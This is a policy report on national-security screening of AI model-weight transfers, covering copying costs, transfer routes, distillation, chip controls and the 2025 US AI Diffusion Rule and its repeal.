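# Screening transfers and licences of AI model weights on national security grounds

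## Model weights and the ways they change hands

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them can copy it, and can run the model with ordinary software and enough chips. Governments already review exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses, and many of them review foreign purchases of companies whose technology matters to defence. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most advanced models to its export control list, but it never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. Whether the transfer of weights should be treated like an arms shipment or a foreign takeover is still an open question, and much of the answer depends on the physical properties of the file.

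### What the holder of a copy has

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns an input text into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, training sets the weights' values, which determine how the model behaves. The term "parameters" strictly means the weights plus a few other learned numbers, but in practice people use the two words interchangeably.

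Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can pass it on to others or run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. They can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on new data for a new task, which NTIA notes takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. They can quantise it, storing each weight less precisely so that the file is smaller and the model fits on fewer chips.

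Recipients can also remove the safeguards. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the weights, so further training can remove it. The UK AI Security Institute describes this as quick and cheap. Other safeguards, such as filters that check questions and answers for dangerous content, run on the developer's servers and don't come with the file.

To run a model, a holder needs both the weights file and software that arranges the numbers in the right order and does the arithmetic. That software is public for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A new holder of a closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the file private, would want the developer's code or would have to reconstruct it.

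Running a model's weights also requires chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model's public description, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as a machine that can run it. Eight such chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the weights and some working space. One server is therefore enough for a small team with a few competent engineers. Serving millions of people takes data centres full of such servers, so the same stolen or purchased file is worth much more to a state or a large company than to a gang.

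### Dear to train, cheap to copy

Very few organisations can produce the weights of a leading AI model. Such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems.

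Copying a model's weights can take less than half an hour. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a 2-terabyte file, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, would copy it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Two bytes per parameter would double that time, and half a byte, roughly what Kimi K3 uses, would halve it. At one byte per parameter, a 1-gigabit-per-second line, which many households have, would take about four and a half hours. The whole file also fits on a portable drive small enough for a coat pocket.

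A company that ships model weights, unlike one that ships a machine tool, still has them afterwards, as does anyone along the way who kept a copy.

File size is a poor guide to how much work went into a model, and the rules that try to single out the most advanced models mostly use a different measure. Training operations are the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual approximation is:

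training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. Active parameters are those the model uses for any single token. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations.

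The formula counts only active parameters, and many large models use a small share of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. If the developer of the 2-terabyte model described earlier trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations with 100 billion active parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁶, twenty times as many, with all 2 trillion active. WilmerHale's law firm note *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* explains that the US rule of 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The rule would have covered only the second version, but an inspector could not tell the two files apart by size, because both are 2 terabytes and take 27 minutes to copy.

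This rough formula leaves out some of the arithmetic that long texts require, and it needs a correction for later training stages in which much of the computing power is used to generate practice answers.

### Seven routes

A new party can obtain model weights, or the use of them, in several ways, which differ in who ends up with a copy and in what the first holder can do about it later.

| Route | What the other side gets | Can the first holder undo it? |
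|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | Control of the developer and every copy it has; no file need move | Only by buying the company back |
| Sale of the weights alone | A copy and the rights to it; the seller may promise to delete its own | Only if the buyer agrees |
| Licence, exclusive or non-exclusive | Usually a copy, with terms on its use | The right to use it can end; the copy may survive |
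| Hosting in a foreign data centre | A copy on foreign soil, often still under the developer's control | Yes, while the developer controls the machines |
| Publication | A copy for anyone | No |
| Theft | A copy for the thief | No |
| Access without possession | Answers from the model, and no copy | Yes, by closing the account |

The best-known licence is the one between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025, under which it kept rights to the model weights, the model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning the models, among other things. A serious buyer would generally want the architecture and code as well as the weights. Microsoft's rights were exclusive at the time, and it held a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's business, worth about $135 billion. The two companies amended the deal on 27 April 2026. The licence to OpenAI's models and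 products still runs through 2032, but Microsoft (2026) described it as non-exclusive from then on.

An exclusive licence bars the developer from giving anyone else the same rights, while a non-exclusive one lets it license the weights to other companies, each of which may hold a copy with its own servers, staff and security. A government that wants to track copies would want to know about every such licence. Weights licensed by one American company to another may not cross a border until one of them puts a copy on a server abroad.

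The legal basis for such a licence is less secure than the sums involved would suggest. Software licences are mostly copyright licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent, but that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright because it requires a human author. If that is right, a developer must rely on contract and secrecy. A contract binds only those who signed it, and secrecy lasts only until somebody leaks the file. This slightly strengthens the case for screening, since private law may do less than the parties assume to stop a transferred copy from spreading further.

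A deal that looks like a licence may be written as another kind of contract. On 12 January 2026, Google and Apple jointly announced that Google's Gemini models would be the basis of Apple's next generation of models (Google, 2026). The newsletter article *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* relays press reports that Apple pays about $1 billion a year and that the companies wrote the deal as a cloud-computing contract instead of a licence. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple then built its own family of models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ability passed from Google to Apple, but the companies have not said whether Apple ever received a file of Gemini's weights.

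Hosting abroad is harder for outsiders to detect, because the developer often keeps running its own model and no one announces a transfer. In May 2025, in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and several other partners, in coordination with the US government. According to EnterpriseAM, G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle operate it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction on 18 November 2026, with G42 as the likely owner of the chips.

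OpenAI already runs models in the country, at that site or elsewhere. In late November 2026, its help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* offered eligible business and university customers the GPT-5.6 models on chips in the United Arab Emirates. The page did not mention weights, but a chip can't run a model whose weights are somewhere else, so a copy of a leading American closed-weight model must be on machines in the Emirates. The service ran the older GPT-5.2 at launch, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, so new weights arrive with each upgrade.

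The US government did review the hardware for projects of this kind. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that, after a long wait, the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can obtain them without a deal. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership* reported that Humain, with the American chip company Groq, had put two of OpenAI's open-weight models on servers in Saudi Arabia. Humain could have done this without asking OpenAI. The French company Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server that anyone could order to stop. Theft gives a thief much the same access, but to a model that the developer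 meant to keep to itself. RAND, a US research institute, calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels".

Most people who use AI never handle model weights. They have access, which means they send requests to a model that someone else runs. Access ranges from a chat window, to a connection through which a customer's own software sends requests, to services that let a customer fine-tune a model without ever holding it. The developer can monitor, filter, limit or cut off all of these. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the old categories fail here because what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". He adds that the weights of American frontier models stay on US territory. That is usually true, but OpenAI's Emirati service is an exception, and OpenAI offers European customers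 the same arrangement. Whether access alone can count as an export came into dispute in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models.

### The legal tools, and what screening would involve

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for civilian goods and technology with military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter checks whether its item is on the control list, then whether the destination and recipient require a licence, and then whether a standing exception covers the export. If a licence is required and there is no exception, the exporter applies for a licence and waits for a decision. The regulations cover items of American origin wherever they are,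 and also some foreign-made items with enough American content or made with American technology. BIS may announce in advance a presumption of approval for some destinations and a presumption of denial for others.

If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, US law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export, even though nothing has left the United States. This matters to AI developers because they hire from all over the world. If weights are put on the control list, engineers of some nationalities may need a licence to do the jobs they already have. The 2025 rule narrowed this requirement by exempting permanent employees of companies based in a group of favoured countries.

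In an investment review, a government examines who owns a business. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies and some smaller stakes in them, and other countries have similar systems. The reviewing body can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, or stop it (in the United States, through the president). Investment review is the natural tool for the sale of a company. An export licence may not apply to such a sale, because the buyer gains control of the weights when the shares change hands, while the file stays on the same disks. If a foreign investor wanted a stake like Microsoft's in OpenAI, reviewers would want to know whether the stake came with rights to the weights.

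Screening a transfer of weights might work as follows. Suppose an American developer wants to license a closed-weight model to a bank in Brazil, which would run it in its own data centre. The developer first tells officials what the model can do, how many operations were used to train it, who owns the bank and where the copy would be kept. Officials then review the risk that the bank misuses the weights, has them stolen or passes them on. They might refuse the transfer or approve it with conditions, for example that the copy stays in one secured building, that only named staff can access it and that the bank reports on its use.

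All of this has to happen before the transfer. A government that regrets selling fighter aircraft can eventually ground them by withholding spare parts, but weights need none. Weights go out of date as better models appear, but until then a copy held by the wrong recipient works as well as the original. The procedure also needs an applicant and a named recipient, as in a sale, a licence or a hosting contract. It does not work for publication, which has no particular recipient to vet, or for theft, where no one files a notice.

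## Whether withholding weights slows a rival

Refusing a licence keeps one set of weights from one recipient, which helps national security only if a rival could not soon get something as good another way. In most of the American debate the rival is China, and the argument for control has three premises: the weights of a leading model confer military, intelligence or cyber capability, nobody can recall a copy, and a rival without the copy would wait a long time for an equivalent. The third premise is the most disputed and the easiest to quantify.

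### Who holds the premises

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes Claude, argues strongly that AI has military value. It reports that China's armed forces already buy commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It predicts that a state will be able to field a new AI capability within weeks. The US government largely agrees about AI's military value, and cites weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as reasons for restricting chips.

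The public evidence is strongest for hacking. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Stronger models than GLM 5.3 exist, so the premise looks sound for cyber capability. Outsiders know more about what the Chinese military buys for the battlefield than about how well it works.

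Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who criticise export controls in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, accept that a model with strong hacking skills could give a hostile actor real advantages if its guardrails failed. But they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which benefits a country as it spreads through industry, and they doubt that reaching some level of ability first is worth much.

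Few people dispute that a copy of the weights cannot be recalled once transferred. But the copy loses its value when the rival gets an equally good model from another source, so if that takes two months, the harm from the transfer lasts two months.

The value of withholding weights therefore depends largely on how long a rival would take to catch up. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies cut off China's remaining access to American chips and to distillation, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Graylin and Rosenwasser respond that Chinese models are already at or near the frontier, and that attempts to deny China access may have helped them get there faster. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells closed-weight models and competes with the Chinese developers.

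### How much time a refusal buys

Suppose a rival wants the abilities of a model that came out today. It has several routes to them, each of which takes some number of months, and it will arrive by the fastest. Refusing a licence then gains:

delay gained = months by the fastest remaining route − months to put a licensed copy to use

The numbers in this table are illustrative assumptions: a licensed copy takes 1 month to put to use, an equally good published model will appear in 5 months, distillation would take 7 months, and training without any such help would take 16 months.

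| What happens | Fastest route left | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants the licence | Licensed copy, 1 month | 0 months |
| Government refuses | Published model, 5 months | 4 months |
| Government refuses and stops distillation | Published model, 5 months | 4 months |
| Government refuses, and nobody publishes an equal model | Distillation, 7 months | 6 months |
| Government refuses, stops distillation, and nobody publishes an equal model | Own training, 16 months | 15 months |

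Stopping distillation alone does not delay the rival here, because the rival did not need it. If published models are also unavailable, stopping distillation delays the rival by nine months. If a thief could deliver the weights in three months, simply refusing to supply them would delay the rival by only two months.

Uncertainty about how long each route will take shortens the expected delay further. Suppose a rival has two independent routes, each equally likely to take 4 months or 10. Each takes 7 months on average, but the faster of the two averages only 5.5, because there is a three in four chance that at least one takes 4. A government that estimates each route separately and then picks the smallest average will overestimate the delay.

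A government that refuses every new model keeps its rival five months behind instead of one, but the gap does not grow with each refusal.

The routes also overlap, in ways that depend on the rival. The best published models are Chinese, and their developers built them with their own chips, engineers and distillation rather than by downloading other developers' models. For China, the lag of published models behind the frontier therefore roughly measures how well all its routes work together. Iran or a criminal group has no leading developer, so downloading published models is a separate route for them, and probably the fastest. A US licence rule for closed weights does not affect that route, whatever comes of American proposals to restrict Chinese open models.

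Delaying a rival by a few months can be useful, though much less so if defenders don't use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reports that, with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a hostile intelligence service had received the weights on the same day as the partners got access, it could have looked for the same bugs before they were fixed.

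### How far published models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones as of 3 December 2026. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed-weight model scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and the day the open weights were published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that score. Earlier lags were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

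By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is more useful for the delay model, since a free counterpart to Fable 5.1 took about that long to appear. If anything, 64 days is slightly too low, because the method counts a closed model as matched even when it scored higher than the open one. Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368 to Kimi's 337, does not yet have a free counterpart.

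Other general measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own index, using data from January to May 2026. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. By Mozilla's figures, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If that pace held, closed models could handle tasks 4.5 times as long with a 12-month lead and about 20 times as long with a 24-month lead, so the lead Anthropic hopes for would be a different kind of advantage from today's.

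The gap is wider in cyber skills, where it matters most for security. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index of these skills, was six to seven months behind closed models. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet out.

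Test scores may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tried models on tasks from its own office, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined work.

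The public lag may understate or overstate the real one because it leaves out private models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A foreign buyer of such a model's weights would gain more than the public lag suggests. Chinese companies may also be holding back strong models, as Anthropic observes that they seem to be moving away from open release. If so, the published models understate what China has.

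Refusing to transfer a model's weights to someone who would download a published model instead therefore seems to delay them by about two to five months in general ability and perhaps six or seven months in cyber ability. If published models already match the one withheld, the refusal causes no delay.

### Distillation

Distillation requires only access to the stronger model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used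 repeatedly.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, they have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They gained access through cloud providers, resellers that conceal the customer's identity, and a grey market of proxies, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

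At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors in their terms of use.

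Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between US and Chinese models. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady Chinese lag since early 2025 fits a repeating cycle, with a few months from distillation to release, better than it fits independent invention. It also argues that without distillation America's lead might be far larger than seven months.

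The steady lag is weak evidence, because two groups of engineers who read the same papers and increase their computing power at similar rates could also stay a few months apart. Meta and Amazon are not among the accused, yet Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo is further behind than Kimi.

These quantities suggest that distillation plays an important but partial role. A leading model may train on tens of trillions of tokens, so ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. They can have a much larger effect than that share suggests, because a modest number of good worked answers late in training can teach a model how to approach hard problems. But the developer still has to pay for everything before that stage. Reuters also reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced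 computing power.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long distillation alone takes. The lag of the Chinese models already includes that time, so distillation and training together take China roughly two to seven months. Refusing to license weights does not prevent distillation, since a paid account is enough to do it. A licensed copy would still make it easier, because the holder could ask unlimited questions unobserved and read the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the answer alone.

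### Training with Chinese chips and rented ones

Without distillation, China would depend on its own research and on chips, of which it has far fewer than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit its ability to expand.

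*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings can use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably fill them. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

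By a rough calculation, Horinger could complete 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in the US rule of 2025, in about 36 days if it did nothing else. This assumes that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of that. A run ten times as large would take Horinger almost a year and Colossus 2 less than a month. China can therefore still train a model that would have counted as very advanced in early 2025, but the shortage limits its capacity for runs of the next size up and for the many experiments that a laboratory does before committing to a large run.

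Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting American chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented computing power at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, around twelve times that of Horinger, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Until November 2026, US law restricted the sale of such chips to Chinese companies but not their remote use.

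The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same document formally repealed the 2025 rule on model weights.

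The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. An operator that starts supplying a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived needs a licence at that point. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions". BIS decides licence applications case by case. The rule exempts recommendation systems of the kind that shops and social media use.

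*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The operator must combine the totals of data centres that it has linked to work as one.

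A customer just below that limit would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ training operations. But 760 H100s fill 95 eight-chip servers, which is plenty for running a leading model, fine-tuning it or training a small one on distilled answers. The rule could therefore slow Chinese training considerably but do little to stop a Chinese company from using weights it already has. The rule's effect also depends heavily on foreign operators, whom Washington can influence mainly because they want to buy more American chips.

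### Whether chips are the better point of control

Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Feith makes a similar case in a Hudson Institute text, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Chips are also practical to control because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make and customs officers can seize. A rival needs chips for training, for distillation and for running a model once it has the weights, so controlling chips slows several routes at once. In the delay model, refusing a licence removes one route but doesn't slow the others.

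Graylin and Rosenwasser see the record of chip controls as a warning. They write that after three years of tightening restrictions, the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. They are right about the trend, at least for 2025, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be if China had been free to buy the chips. Chinese companies could also smuggle chips in or rent them legally abroad during those years. According to Feith, executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. Their statements suggest that the controls had some effect.

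There is also evidence on the other side. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that when Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying it, although it outperformed the Chinese chips available to them. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* cites a shortage of capital as well as chips: Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

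The November rule should help settle this question. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months as controls on chips and distillation tighten. If the rule is well enforced and the lag widens during 2027, the argument for chip controls becomes much stronger. The evidence will favour Graylin and Rosenwasser if Chinese developers stay three months behind despite losing most of their rented computing power.

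Even if chips are the better place to start, withholding weights is still useful, and more so the better the chip controls work. Without those controls it achieves little, because a rival that can train freely loses only a few months when it is refused a copy. If the controls mean that a rival would need a year for the training run, refusing it a copy can delay it by up to a year. With access to the weights, that rival could undo the effect of the controls by copying a file in half an hour.

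### What denial costs

Graylin and Rosenwasser object more broadly that denying access loses the United States trust, customers and influence. Their main example is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that no border could close off. Soon afterwards the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also built national models on Qwen.

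Some of this evidence is weaker than they think. No company trains a model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of GLM-5.2. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026, but that growth began long before June. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, attributes the worldwide uptake of Chinese models to permissive licences, aggressive pricing and open collaboration. Developers who choose by price would probably have switched even without the order.

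Their example is also about access that millions of people had come to depend on. Few foreign customers hold a copy of an American closed-weight model, so refusing a new licence takes away little that anyone already relies on. The refusal hurts a narrower group, such as banks, ministries and hospitals that want a model on their own machines because they don't trust a foreign company to keep the service running. For them the obvious substitute is an open-weight model, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese one is about three months ahead of the best American one. Anthropic favours strict controls, but in its scenario of American failure, China wins customers around the world with low prices and models they can run on their own premises.

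This is a reason to treat recipients differently. Suppose that refusing to supply a Chinese company delays China by four months, and that if a bank in Brazil received the same weights, there would be a one in ten chance of them leaking to China while still useful. Refusing the bank would then delay China by 0.4 months on average, or about twelve days. Supplying the bank under security conditions that halved the risk of a leak would preserve six of those days and keep the bank as a customer.

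## The 2025 US licence rule for model weights and its repeal

The United States has issued only one general rule on who may receive a copy of a leading closed-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of its 41 pages concern chips. On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced under the Trump administration that it would not enforce the rule, so no exporter ever had to apply for a licence to transfer weights. The text is still worth reading closely because its drafters had to settle most of the questions that any licence rule for weights would raise.

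### What the new list entry covered

Each item on the US control list has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the parameters of AI models whose training took 10²⁶ or more operations. *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes the definition of parameters as "any value learned during training".

The entry left out the architecture and the code, which do not make a working model without the weights. BIS reasoned that both are often public or can be reverse engineered, whereas producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips several months.

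BIS also excluded published weights, and it tried to exclude closed models weaker than the best published one. It put no new restrictions on access. BIS wanted to control where copies of the weights were and who held them.

### Who could receive a copy

Exporting a covered file required a licence for every destination, including Canada. Holders also needed a licence to send the file from one foreign country to another or to pass it to someone else in the same country. BIS made the rule this broad because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips, and weights are much easier to pass on than chips.

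License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) would have exempted most transfers among close allies from the licence requirement. It was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company did not qualify if its ultimate parent had its headquarters elsewhere. The recipient could keep its copy of the weights in most countries, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and the data centre had to meet security conditions.

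Everyone else needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The table applies these provisions to some transfers of a closed model above the threshold.

| Transfer | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|
| American developer to a German carmaker's data centre in Germany | No licence, if the site meets the security conditions |
| American developer to its own servers in the United Arab Emirates | No licence, on the same condition |
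| American developer to a bank in Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| American developer to the Brazilian bank's subsidiary in London | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| French developer, with Nvidia chips in France, to a hospital in Switzerland | US licence needed, presumption of denial |
| American developer to a foreign customer who only sends requests | No licence |

OpenAI's current service in the Emirates would probably have qualified for the exception, provided that the site was secure enough and OpenAI did not share the model weights. If OpenAI had applied for a licence to give a copy to its Emirati partner G42, BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

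The rule let a middle tier of countries buy limited quantities of chips, but it had no such tier for weights. The Brazilian bank therefore faced the same presumption as a Chinese company, although the expected harm from supplying the bank is far smaller. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the favoured list, so a Polish or Portuguese company was in the same position as the bank.

BIS was inconsistent about the presumption. One passage of its explanation applies a presumption of denial to every application involving these weights, while another gives the favoured destinations a presumption of approval. The binding text is the regulation, which AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). It applies the presumption of denial only to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside those destinations. The London subsidiary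 would therefore face a presumption of denial because of its ownership, even though its location would favour approval.

### Models trained abroad

The French developer in the table needs permission from the US government to supply a Swiss hospital because of a foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend US export law to products made abroad with American technology. The United States already had one for advanced chips, so a chip made in Taiwan can fall under the EAR.

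BIS added another foreign direct product rule, this one for model weights. It treated a data centre as a plant, the chips and servers as its "major components", and the weights as its product. If the chips or servers came under the EAR and appeared in the relevant entries of the control list, any weights the plant produced above the threshold also came under the EAR, regardless of who owned the plant or where the weights were going. The developer had to apply the same tests as an American exporter, with the same exception for recipients from favoured countries.

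A covered foreign model remained covered after fine-tuning or quantisation, even if the developer did that work on chips outside US control. Otherwise a company could have avoided the rule by doing nearly all the training on Nvidia chips and the last few hours on chips the US did not control.

BIS justified this reach by arguing that nobody can train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers use chips made with American technology. That described early 2025 reasonably well, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger could now train such a model in about five weeks. Whether the rule would have covered a model trained there depends on how much American technology went into Huawei's chips, and a Chinese developer would have had little reason to ask BIS for permission either way.

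The provision had more force for European developers, since they buy American-designed chips openly and want to keep buying them. It was also harder to defend to their governments, because the hospital's copy of the weights might never enter the United States and the only American contribution was the equipment.

### Cloud firms and red flag 28

A foreign company can also train a model inside the United States. Suppose an Emirati company rents a large cluster of chips in Texas from a cloud firm. The finished weights stay in Texas until the Emirati company downloads them, so the export takes place after the cloud firm has supplied the computing power for training.

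BIS dealt with this case in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead. The new red flag 28 applied when a firm provided computing services to help train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 and the customer, or its ultimate parent, had headquarters outside the favoured countries. BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would export the weights without a licence and that the firm would then have aided and abetted the breach. The firm was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the firm had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to get one.

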